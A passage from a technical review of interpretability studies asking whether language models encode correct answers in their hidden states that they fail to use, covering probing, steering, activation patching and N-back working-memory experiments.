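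The low scores for the final answer could mean that the probe was too insensitive to find it. To check this, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state, retrained the probe and measured its accuracy. With the vector at full strength, the probe found the final answer 97.5% of the time. At a tenth of that strength it found it 31.7% of the time, and at 3% strength, 24.9%. Without the added vector, its accuracy at the last layer was 22.1%. So if the model encodes its final answer in this form, the signal is weaker than the weakest one they added. The model could still encode the answer in some other form, since they tested only this one. It may also not have worked out the answer by then.

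In another experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and the final answer was easier to decode than the next option mentioned. Probe performance was 62.8 points above baseline for the final answer and 23.0 points above baseline for the next option. The model, task, probe and token positions all differed from the first experiment, so Han and colleagues could not identify the cause of the reversal.

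The result of a location probe at the last token of a prompt is similarly ambiguous. The model is about to write its answer there, so the probe may pick up the position of whatever item the model is about to copy, rather than the position of the target. These positions are the same when the model answers correctly, so only error trials can show which one the probe reads.

### A map in the hidden states that does not help with the task

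In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a model picks up from its prompt but fails to use. Their task comes from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researcher places unrelated words on a grid, for example 16 words in a 4-by-4 square, and generates a sequence by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. The model sees only the sequence, such as "apple bird milk sand", and has to name a word that could come next.

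After enough steps, the hidden states of neighbouring words move closer together, until they resemble a map of the grid. One measure of this is the normalised Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average hidden state for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For three words in a row whose states lie at points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 and all pairs together 1 + 1 + 4, so E is 1/3. If the three states were equally far apart, E would be 2/3. A lower value means a better map.

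Lepori and colleagues tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B in two conditions. In one, they put the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue the sequence. In the other, the user's message contained the walk and an instruction to predict the next word, so several formatting tokens and an answer marker came between the walk and the prediction. The models reliably named a valid next word when continuing the sequence but struggled when given the instruction, and longer walks did not help. The map was about equally good in both conditions, and if anything slightly better with the instruction.

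The models did no better when they had to apply a rule to the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave examples that linked each word to the one two steps below it, and the models had to continue the pattern for a new word. Their accuracy was about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning models from 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

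Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, suggests why the map might be inert. Some attention heads mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which on a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaging random vectors with their neighbours once is enough to produce a grid. Other heads, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy whatever followed them, which always gives a valid next step. When Arditi switched off the 32 strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the probability on valid next words fell from about 0.90 to 0.40, but the map remained. Switching off 32 random heads lowered that probability only to about 0.85.

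This copying rule would also explain the gap between the two conditions. When the model continues the sequence, the current token is the last word of the walk, which the heads can look up. After the instruction, the current token is a formatting token that never occurred in the walk.

Other evidence suggests that models make some use of the map. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on either a grid or a ring of the same size, and computed the average difference between the hidden states. Adding this difference during a walk on the ring shifted the model's predictions about 45% of the way towards those it would make on the grid. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The model was only continuing the sequence, however, so it might still leave the map unused after an instruction.

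*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) shows that Qwen3 models can be made to use the map more without making it easier to decode. The rule task was preceded by up to 32 solved examples from other grids. Accuracy rose, but a linear probe for which words were neighbours kept the same AUC, so its score alone would not have revealed the change. Erasing the map did more damage relative to erasing random directions when the prompt contained solved examples. Part of the accuracy gain had other causes, such as ruling out candidates.

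### Steering with information the probes cannot find

A decodable signal may have no effect, and a model may also be able to produce an answer that probes cannot find in its hidden states. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) averaged the hidden states on prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Adding this difference to the last token's hidden state often made a model perform the task without examples. Nadaf then tried to decode the correct answers from the unsteered model's hidden states.

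The study covered 12 tasks in six models, or 72 combinations. In ten of them, steering worked but the logit lens did not find the answer at any layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the correct answer 88.0% of the time, while the logit lens had it among its top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. A small neural network trained as a probe found the answer in five of the ten cases, including this one. In the other five, every decoder failed.

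Three of those five cases concern the colours of objects, where the test could show little because ten guesses cover most of the possible colours. The probe's top ten guesses contained the right colour 82% to 88% of the time, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well. The first probe's low selectivity is therefore weak evidence that the information was absent in these three cases, and the evidence from the other two is stronger.

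According to Nadaf, the added vector works like an instruction, such as "give the capital", and the remaining layers compute the answer from it. Likewise, a model might still be able to find a passage even if a probe for the passage's location fails.

### Four tests for a claim about location

The main objection has a good reply in the case of passage location: successful decoding shows that the model has matched the question to the passage, even if no later layer uses the signal. The location of the target passage depends on the question, and a linear probe that sees only the last token's hidden state can't compare the question with the passages itself. Tense and parts of speech, by contrast, are properties of the text, so a network can carry them along without using them.

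This is a strong argument that some matching took place, but it does not show that the match was clear enough to use. A probe trained on 110,000 prompts can pick up a slight preference for the right passage that is too weak to outweigh the competing passages when the model writes its answer. The reply also assumes that nothing else gives the target away, which is less certain for documents than for key-value pairs. Four tests would show how much a location probe reveals about the model's errors:

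1. Score the probe on error trials alone, and record how often it gives the position of the item the model actually copied. In Han and colleagues' MMLU experiment, a probe trained to predict the model's own answers gave the model's wrong answer on 79.8% of the questions it got wrong, and the correct one on 11.5%. A location probe that behaved like this would be tracking the mistake.

2. Compare the probe with controls. Random labels show how much it can memorise, and a classifier that sees the documents without the question shows whether their format gives the target away. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show why such baselines matter. No single probe they tested found the step at which a model's reasoning failed more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the text. If the probe predicts whether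 the answer will be correct, it also needs a control for position, because accuracy varies with position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the labels among hidden states from the same position, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising the position alone.

3. Train the probe only on correct trials, with every target position equally common, and test it on error trials. If it still works, the location is present in the same form as when the model answers correctly. If only a probe trained on errors works, the information may be in a form that the later layers cannot use. Matsutani and colleagues found a difference of this kind: probes trained on prompts with solved examples failed on prompts without them, although new probes trained on the latter worked well.

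4. Erase the signal on correct trials and strengthen it on error trials. If the model uses the location, erasing it should lower accuracy more than removing random directions does, provided that a newly trained probe confirms that the signal is gone. This has to be done at several layers, since the model may use the location early. If strengthening the signal for the correct position turns wrong answers into right ones, the original signal was probably too weak to determine the output. An intervention on a model's internals has improved answers in the N-back memory test, discussed below.

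## Decoding the correct value on wrong answers: key-value binding over long distances

In February 2026, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues reported in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* how well a probe trained to predict the correct answer, rather than its position, did on error trials alone. In the most favourable setting, the probe predicted the correct value on 74% of the errors they examined, compared with 2% for guessing. With twice as much filler text in the prompt, it did so on only 39%. The correct value was always the first one in the prompt, so the probe may have decoded the first value rather than the answer to the question.

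### Two tasks with one-word answers

Both tasks assign words to keys, add filler and then ask for one of the words. In the two-key task (COMPETING_VARS in the paper), the model has to ignore the value of another key:

```
KEY1 = [apple]
... filler ...
KEY2 = [banana]
... filler ...
What is KEY1? KEY1 = [
```

In the first-value task (PRIMACY_RECENCY), the same key receives several values:

```
KEY = [alpha]
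... filler ...
KEY = [beta]
... filler ...
KEY = [gamma]
... filler ...
What was the FIRST value of KEY? KEY = [
```

The correct continuations are "apple" and "alpha". Every value is a short English word encoded as a single token, so the model answers in one step and cannot go wrong partway through copying, as it might with a 128-bit identifier. Each prompt has about 50 candidate words, so chance accuracy is about 2%.

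The filler in the main experiments repeats the competing word, such as "banana", 12 more times at regular intervals. Karim and colleagues often attribute the errors to a bias towards recent values, but the repetition could also cause them.

Tests without such decoys suggest that models do not generally prefer recent values. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models lists that assigned each of 46 categories up to 300 values in turn. With 50 values per category, the models recalled the first value 96.0% of the time. With 300, they recalled the first value 24.6% of the time and the latest about 3%. Overall, all 39 models recalled first values better than latest ones, although small models recalled first values least well.

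### No candidate or the wrong candidate

Karim and colleagues sort the errors by the token to which the model gives the highest logit. In a stage 2A error, that token is something other than a candidate word, such as a punctuation mark. In a stage 2B error, it is the wrong candidate, such as "banana". In stage 1, the model encodes the correct value in its hidden state. Calling both errors "stage 2" assumes that stage 1 succeeded, which only the probe can check.

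Two differences between logits separate the cases:

gate margin = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token

value margin = logit of the correct value − highest logit of any other candidate

Suppose "banana" has a logit of 12, "apple" 10 and "the" 9. The gate margin is +3, so the model answers with a candidate, but the value margin is −2, so it answers "banana" instead of the correct "apple". This is a stage 2B error, and "banana" is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as "apple". If "the" had a logit of 13 instead, the gate margin would be −1 and the error would belong to stage 2A.

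The mix of errors depends heavily on the filler. The table shows results on the two-key task for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with 800 prompts per row.

| Filler | Filler tokens | Accuracy | Errors in stage 2A | Errors in stage 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With repeated competitor | 128 | 99.9% | 0% | 100% |
| With repeated competitor | 256 | 10.7% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| With repeated competitor | 512 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
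| One token repeated | 128 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| One token repeated | 256 | 2.6% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| One token repeated | 512 | 0.0% | 98.8% | 1.3% |

Karim and colleagues conclude that stage 2B errors dominate when these tasks are hard. That holds for filler with the repeated competitor (although the 100% in the top row represents a single error). With one neutral token repeated, the model mostly fails to give a candidate. Nearly all errors were of this kind in a variant with one key and 128 tokens of repetitive filler. Accuracy was 6.5%, yet the correct value had the highest logit among the candidates 99.6% of the time, so the model usually began its reply with something that was not a candidate.

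### The correct value in the last layer

For each task and filler length, Karim and colleagues recorded hidden states at the last token of 800 prompts. They trained a linear probe on half of the prompts to predict the correct word, and tested it on the stage 2B errors in the other half. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the input vectors (layer 0), halfway through the network (layer 18) and at the last layer (layer 35). The final column is the last-layer accuracy multiplied by the share of errors that belong to stage 2B.

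| Task | Filler tokens | Stage 2B share of errors | Layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 | Share of all errors decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-key | 256 | 64.1% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 73.9% | 47% |
| Two-key | 512 | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 39.0% | 38% |
| First-value | 256 | 75.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 35.4% | 27% |
| First-value | 512 | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 12% |

At 256 tokens in the two-key task, the probe was right on roughly 150 of about 205 stage 2B errors. The probe's success here was therefore not limited to prompts the model answered correctly, a possibility that Lu and colleagues' averages could not rule out for documents. The percentages in the final column are minimums, because the paper gives no probe results for stage 2A errors. The percentages also depend on the choice of words. The model answered 20.0% of the two-key prompts correctly in this run but 10.7% in the run that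 classified the errors, with the same settings and slightly different candidates.

The value is barely readable halfway through the network, where Lu and colleagues found the signal for a document's location near its peak. Location becoming readable before the value fits a model that first locates an item and then fetches its content, but three layers are too few to show where the value becomes readable.

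With more filler, the probe fails on most errors. At 512 tokens it misses the correct value on 61% of stage 2B errors in the two-key task and on 88% in the first-value task. Those errors provide no evidence of a readout failure. The value may never have reached the last token, or the state there may hold it in a form that a linear probe misses. The probe was also trained on only 400 prompts, which give about eight examples per word.

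The output also gets worse at the longer distance. In the two-key task, the average value margin falls from −1.81 at 256 tokens to −7.26 at 512, so the probability of a wrong candidate rises from about 6 to about 1,400 times that of the correct one. The errors at 512 tokens are therefore large, yet the probe can still recover the correct value from two in five of them.

Karim and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the loss of signal. They treat the filler as a chain of noisy steps, each of which passes on at most a fixed fraction of the information about the value. If each step kept 99.9%, 1,024 steps would keep about 36%. But attention can copy the value directly from the original assignment to the last token, bypassing the filler. Competition from other tokens for attention is an equally plausible reason for the loss.

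### The answer or the first value in the prompt

The two-key prompts always ask for KEY1, which comes first, and the other task always asks for the first value. A probe could therefore score well by decoding the first value in the prompt, whatever the question was. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models look up items partly by their position in a list, so such a signal is plausible. The hidden state would then contain the correct word without marking it as the answer. Asking for KEY2 in half of the prompts, with everything else unchanged, would test whether the probe decodes the requested value or just the first one.

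Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, ran a test of this kind on 16 open models. Their prompts list eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one randomly chosen noun. The researchers kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. A probe that always read the first value would be right 12.5% of the time. The probes scored 37 percentage points higher on average, so their output did depend on which noun the question was about.

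The signal was weaker on error trials. Fourteen models made enough errors to measure, and their probes averaged 32% accuracy, against 12.5% for a random choice among the listed action words. The best result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B. Qwen2.5-3B, the model that Karim and colleagues probed, reached 21.8%. The 74% accuracy therefore does not carry over to a similar task in the same model, but the tasks differ in several ways, so the fixed question may not explain the whole drop.

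Some of these scores are closer to chance than they look. When the model wrongly names a listed word, a guess among the other seven would be right 14.3% of the time. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, at 13.8%, and OLMoE, at 15.0%, show no clear signal above that baseline. The test with changing questions also pools correct and wrong answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe followed the question 34.3% of the time, close to the model's own accuracy of 35.6%, so much of that success may come from prompts the model answers correctly.

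Stronger results come from somewhat larger models and more natural prompts. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about music, meals or learning style, then asked the model for the current value of one preference. When the model gave an outdated value, a last-layer probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, the averages were between 3.2% and 6.4%. In these dialogues the correct value always comes after at least one older value and before updates to other preferences, so a probe could not succeed by reading the first or last value in the prompt.

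### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues express "present but not used" with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With 50 equally likely words, the uncertainty about the correct value is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.91 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Let V be the correct value, H the last token's final hidden state, and Y the candidate with the highest logit. Then

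available information = I(V; H)

used information = I(V; Y)

routing efficiency = used information / available information

The model computes Y from H, so Y cannot contain more information about V than H does, and the ratio lies between 0 and 1. A readout failure in this sense means that H contains much information about V but Y contains little of it, so the ratio is low.

Fano's inequality turns an error rate into a lower limit on information. With M equally likely values and an error rate ε, it gives

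I(V; Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The formula starts from the full uncertainty and subtracts what an observer of Y could at most still be missing: whether the answer is right, and, if it is wrong, which of the other M − 1 values is correct.

In the two-key task at 256 tokens, the correct value had the highest logit among the candidates in 25.5% of the prompts. (The model's actual accuracy was lower, at 20.0%, because it sometimes replied with a token outside the candidate set.) So ε is 0.745, and

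3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 ≈ 0.45 nats

The last-layer probe was right on 73.9% of stage 2B errors. With ε = 0.261, the same formula gives

3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 ≈ 2.32 nats

The 2.32 nats are only a proxy for the available information, as Karim and colleagues acknowledge. The formula requires all 50 values to be equally likely. The researchers ensured this across all prompts, but it may not hold among the errors. If the model mostly failed on certain words, those words would be more common among its errors and easier to guess. In an extreme case where only ten words led to errors, the uncertainty about the correct value could not exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so no probe could extract 2.32.

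The two figures also cover different prompts (all prompts for the 0.45, only stage 2B errors for the 2.32), so dividing one by the other does not give the routing efficiency.

A low value for the lower limit on used information doesn't mean that little was used, either. Suppose a model always answered with the word after the correct one in a fixed circular list of the candidates. Its accuracy would be zero and Fano's limit would be close to zero, but the correct answer could be worked out from each wrong one, so the used information would be the full 3.91 nats. This is unlikely here, because a wrong answer that repeats an unrelated competitor carries almost no information about the correct value. Counting which wrong word the model gave for each correct one would show whether it happens.

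A different problem is that Y records only the winning candidate, while the model's scores for the other candidates may still reveal the correct one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example with two equally common labels, 0 and 1. The hidden state equals the correct label. The model always gives label 0 a logit of 0, and gives label 1 a logit of −2 when the correct label is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so it always answers 0. A probe on the hidden state recovers the correct label on every error, but the second logit also reveals it. The output layer has lost no information, and the model fails only because it chooses the label with the highest score.

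They then looked for such a loss in Pythia-1.4B, training separate decoders on the final hidden state and on the logits of 25 candidates. On 193 errors, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, and a finer comparison of their probabilities showed no difference. The test used 20 training examples per word and one small model, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. Repeating it on the Qwen errors would show whether the 50 candidate logits lack information about the correct value or only score another value higher.

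### Copying activations from successful runs

To find out which parts of the network produce the errors, Karim and colleagues used activation patching. They paired prompts that had the same keys and values in the same places but different filler. One prompt had random filler, and the other had filler with the repeated competitor, which led to an error. They copied the output of one attention or MLP block at a time from the first run into the second, and measured

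restoration = (patched margin − failed margin) / (successful margin − failed margin)

The margin is the logit of the correct value minus that of its competitor. A restoration of 1 means the patch closed the whole gap between the runs, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative number means it shifted the margin further towards the competitor.

| Model | Task | Best attention block | Last MLP block |
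|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Two-key | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First-value | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | First-value | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers restore the correct value and late MLPs corrupt it. The evidence for attention is modest but consistent. At least one late attention block helped in each of the three models, but no single block closed more than 36% of the gap.

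The evidence against the late MLPs is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that they cause the errors. If an MLP destroyed the correct answer in the failed run, replacing its output with that from the successful run should help. In Qwen and Gemma, replacing the last MLP's output in this way made the answer worse. Only rescaling and the output matrix follow that MLP, so its output in the failed run must have favoured the correct value more, or opposed it less, than in the successful run. The last MLP may partly compensate for what attention supplies in each run, and a patch that mixes the two runs would upset that balance.

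A similar experiment points to how attention chooses between values. Guo and colleagues paired failed and successful prompts for Qwen2.5-7B in a task where one variable receives several values. Replacing late MLP outputs recovered 13% of the gap on average, while replacing the vectors that attention uses to match the outdated assignments recovered 49%.

### Restating the value near the question

Karim and colleagues inserted a short restatement of the correct key and value every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler. With 1,024 filler tokens in the two-key task, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. In the first-value task, its accuracy rose from 0% to 76.3%. They take this as evidence that the failures depend on distance and that a model can recover from them.

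The restatement puts a copy of the answer within about 128 tokens of the question. At that distance, Qwen2.5-3B had already answered 99.9% of two-key prompts correctly without help, despite the repeated competitor, so it may have read the nearby copy without using anything it had encoded from the original assignment. The test shows that the model can report a value from a short distance, but it does not establish that errors at long distances come from a failure to read out an encoded value.

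Restating can also help when distance is not the problem. In a more natural task based on notes, with answer options in random order, Gemma-2-9b-it answered 33.0% correctly with no filler and 100% with the restatement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved much less, from 43.5% to 58.0% at 1,024 tokens.

The restatement failed in one setting, the first-value task with 2,048 filler tokens, where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy rose only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues explain that the model no longer answered with any of the candidates. However, its average value margin was still −1.35 after the restatement, so the correct value also tended to score below another candidate.

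Restating could in principle help by repeating the answer's format rather than its content. Karim and colleagues describe two controls for this, one with an irrelevant statement in the same format and one that states the competitor's value. They do not report results for either.

Ravulapalli and colleagues report a control of this kind for six models. They used a probe to read the value from the model's hidden state, then inserted the probe's prediction, which was sometimes wrong, before the question. Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average. When they inserted a wrong value in the same format, accuracy fell in all 18 runs, by 9.6 points on average. The content of the inserted text therefore matters, and the hidden states contained enough information about the correct value to help. But the insertion still gave the model another copy of the value close to the question.

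Other interventions leave the prompt unchanged. Guo and colleagues raised the last token's attention scores for the current value and lowered them for outdated ones. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.2% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 41.7% to 88.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while a written reminder brought Llama to only 65.4%. In Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler version with a fixed adjustment barely changed accuracy (40.5% to 41.7%), while a reminder raised it to 98.5%. So a model can often answer correctly without a nearby copy of the value. However, adjusting attention changes which values reach the last token, so it corrects how the model selects a value from the text, not how it reads out a value that has already arrived.

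Ravulapalli and colleagues came closer to testing readout. When the probe and the model's answer disagreed, they added a vector to the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer. The vector pointed from the average state for the model's answer towards the average state for the probe's answer. This method didn't require extra text or the correct answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 points across eight models. The gains ranged from less than 1 point in Qwen2.5-14B, which was already accurate, to 43 points in Pythia-1.4B. Random vectors of the same length corrected 2% to 18% of the errors. Because the probe was sometimes wrong, the targeted vectors also made 3% to 36% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

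This shows that the information a probe reads on error trials is accurate enough to correct many of them. The correction works because the probe is right more often than the model when the two disagree. It does not show why the unaltered model fails, since steering a model strongly enough towards any word can change its output.

### Small models and synthetic prompts

Karim and colleagues limit their claims to synthetic tasks with one-token answers, and leave open whether the same mechanism explains errors when models answer questions about documents. They report probe results for only one 3-billion-parameter model, and not for the models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

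Much larger models handle simple tasks of this kind well. When Guo and colleagues gave a variable 256 outdated values before the current one, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly. Large models still make errors when the updates are more complex. Given logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine of Opus's responses cut off at the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt gave the final state directly. The logs require a model to work out the answer step by step, not just find it, and these models' internal states are not public, so it is unknown whether a probe could have read the correct item from them.

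## Finding the right item and misreading it: the N-back memory test

Guo and colleagues corrected which value a model selects by redirecting its attention, but a model may also make errors after selecting the right value. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) examined both steps on the same errors, using a memory test from psychology and 15 language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters.

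Gong concludes that attention usually finds the right item and that other items then corrupt the decision. The evidence is strong that the hidden states contain position information that barely affects the answers. The evidence about attention is weaker, because it covers only one of the two kinds of error and does not hold in the largest model.

### Letters, lures and sensitivity

In an N-back test, a person or a model sees letters one at a time and has to say whether each letter matches the one N steps earlier. Psychologists use the test to measure working memory, the ability to keep a few items in mind and use them. A 2-back sequence might begin like this:

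| Step | Letter | Letter two steps earlier | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | none | no match |
| 2 | k | none | no match |
| 3 | t | t | match |
| 4 | r | k | no match |
| 5 | k | t | no match |

The current letter is the query, and the letter N steps earlier is the target. The fifth letter is a lure because "k" last appeared three steps back instead of two. People get worse at the test as N grows, and they often answer "match" to lures. It is less obvious why a language model should make the same errors, since the whole sequence stays in its prompt and attention can reach any part of it.

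Gong's sequences had 24 letters and included four lures. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction and three solved sequences before the test sequence, with "m" for match or "-" for no match after every letter. The answers shown for earlier letters were always correct, so one mistake could not lead to another. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

Gong measured how strongly a model preferred "m" to "-" and set the threshold between the two answers on separate sequences. Performance is reported as sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

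d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. With a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 23%, d′ is z(0.81) − z(0.23) = 0.88 − (−0.74), or about 1.6. If 8 of 24 letters are matches, a model that always answers "no match" is right two thirds of the time, but its d′ is 0.

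The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Most false alarms were on lures. At N = 2, the median model accepted 79% of lures one step from the target position, but only 4% of other non-matches.

A model might also fail because it has misunderstood the task. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that weak models given 2-back instructions often did a 1-back task instead, while some stronger ones began correctly and then drifted towards 1-back. Gong checked for this by finding how many items back best fitted each model's answers. This number differed from N in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models with N at 4 or more.

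That check could miss a vaguer misunderstanding of the task. A model that treated any letter from the last few steps as a match would accept both true matches and nearby lures, as most of these models do, and N could still be the best-fitting single distance.

### Two explanations for the same errors

According to the precision account, attention fails to single out the target. A head computes its attention weights by applying softmax to the tokens' scores. If the target's neighbours score almost as high as the target, they receive much of the weight, and their letters influence the answer. Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed this explanation in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, after training very small transformers on the test. As N rose, a model with one layer and one attention head became less accurate, and its attention became more spread out.

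Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that attention must eventually spread out as a prompt gets longer. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by δ, then at the standard softmax setting no token in a prompt of n tokens can receive more than e^δ/n of the head's attention. In Gemma 2B, a small open model, the average δ was 5.69 on about 4,000 tokens of code. At that length, a head with this δ can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. But one head had a δ of 14.78, so the limit affects it only beyond about 2.6 million tokens.

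This limit alone can't explain why performance falls with N, because a 6-back prompt is as long as a 1-back prompt. The precision account works only if models also separate neighbouring positions less well at greater distances.

According to the interference account, attention finds the target, but the content of other recent letters then mixes with it and corrupts the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this across a varied set of pretrained models (*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, also published as *In-Context Superposition*). The models encoded several items in overlapping representations instead of copying only the relevant one. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance, which suggests that the overlap causes at least some of the errors.

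Both accounts predict errors on lures, so the answers alone can't show which account is right. If the precision account is right, attention should miss the target on error trials, and concentrating it should improve the answers. If the interference account is right, attention should reach the target even on error trials, the hidden states should hold enough information to answer correctly, and weakening the other letters' content should help more than concentrating attention.

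### Attention when the model misses a match

Gong used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry out the task. Each model processed two sequences that differed only in the target letter, which changed the correct answer. Gong then copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second and ranked the heads by how much of the first answer they restored. At N = 2, the top head alone restored 16% to 73% of the difference, depending on the model.

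Gong then measured how much attention the five most important heads sent from the query to the target's line and to the lines just before and after it. The heads counted as on target if the target's line received at least as much attention as either neighbour. This standard is lenient, since a target line with 4% of the attention passes if its neighbours have 3% each.

A miss is a true match that the model rejects. In the median model, attention was on target in 84% of misses at N = 2, 93% at N = 3 and 92% at N = 4, about as often as in correctly accepted matches (88% to 91%). Off-target attention therefore cannot explain most misses.

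To see where the answer went wrong, Gong trained a classifier on correct trials only to read the answer from the five heads' outputs, then applied it to the misses. On 27% to 43% of misses, depending on N, the heads attended to the right item and their outputs indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it. On another 41% to 57%, the heads attended to the right item but their outputs already indicated the wrong answer.

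The errors that arise in later layers are the clearest readout failures. In the other errors, the heads attended to the right line but did not pass on the information needed for the decision. The boundary between the two groups is uncertain because the classifier gives only a yes-or-no answer, and noisy outputs would put some errors in each group.

Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an important exception to the medians. Its top heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. The figures for GPT-2 Large were 72% and 54%, but Gong left that model out of the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines.

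The result in Qwen2.5-14B likely arises because larger models spread the task over more heads, so five heads show less of what the model does. When Gong replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages, d′ at N = 2 fell by 1.71 in the smallest Pythia model but by only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-14B. Other heads in the large model may well find the target, but the attention measurements do not show this.

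### Lure errors and the distance of the match

In 91% to 96% of lure errors, one of the target's neighbours, typically the lure, received more attention than the target. Taken alone, this result fits the precision account.

Gong's explanation is that the heads appear to attend to earlier occurrences of the query's letter. On correctly rejected non-matches, they attended to the target position only about 25% of the time, so they do not simply attend N steps back. The earlier occurrence is at the target position on a true match and at the lure's position on a lure trial. The head finds it in both cases, but on lure trials the model errs by accepting the lure as a match despite its position.

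This explanation also limits what the result for misses shows. On a true match, a head that attends to earlier copies of the query's letter will usually attend to the target, even if it has no information about distance. Attention to the target on a miss therefore shows that the head located the repeated letter, but not that it located the position N steps back.

To reject a lure, the model needs information about how far back the repeated letter was. Gong tested whether the hidden states contain this information by training a linear probe to distinguish matches from lures using the hidden state at the query, then testing it on separate sequences. The table gives medians across the 15 models.

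| Measure | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the probe at the best layer tested | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AUC of the model's own preference for "m" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Lure errors that the probe correctly labels as lures | 95% | 86% |

The models' own preferences are therefore only a little better than chance, although the hidden states separate matches from lures almost perfectly. The probe also works on trials where the model accepts the lure. It chooses between only two options, so these percentages are not comparable with Karim and colleagues' 74%, for which the probe had to pick one word out of about 50.

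The position information is missing from the input vectors, peaks in the middle layers and fades towards the output. The location signal for middle documents followed a similar pattern in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

The result varies between model families. In Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, the probe's AUC was 0.997, compared with 0.64 for the model's own preference, and the probe correctly labelled 95% of lure errors. In the four GPT-2 models at N = 3, the probe correctly labelled only 53% to 69% of lure errors, so many of these models' errors may occur because the information is weak or missing.

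### Removing the other letters

Gong then changed the models' internal activations at N = 2, 3 and 4 to see which changes improved performance. To sharpen attention, Gong divided the attention scores of the three most important heads by 0.67 before the softmax. This raises the ratio between any two attention weights to the power of about 1.5, so a target that had twice its neighbour's weight ends up with about 2.8 times its neighbour's.

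The other main intervention made the identities of the distractors (every earlier letter except the target) less distinct without changing their places in the sequence. Gong averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 letters used. The differences between those averages span 19 directions, which together encode a token's letter. For each query, Gong halved every distractor's component along these directions at every layer.

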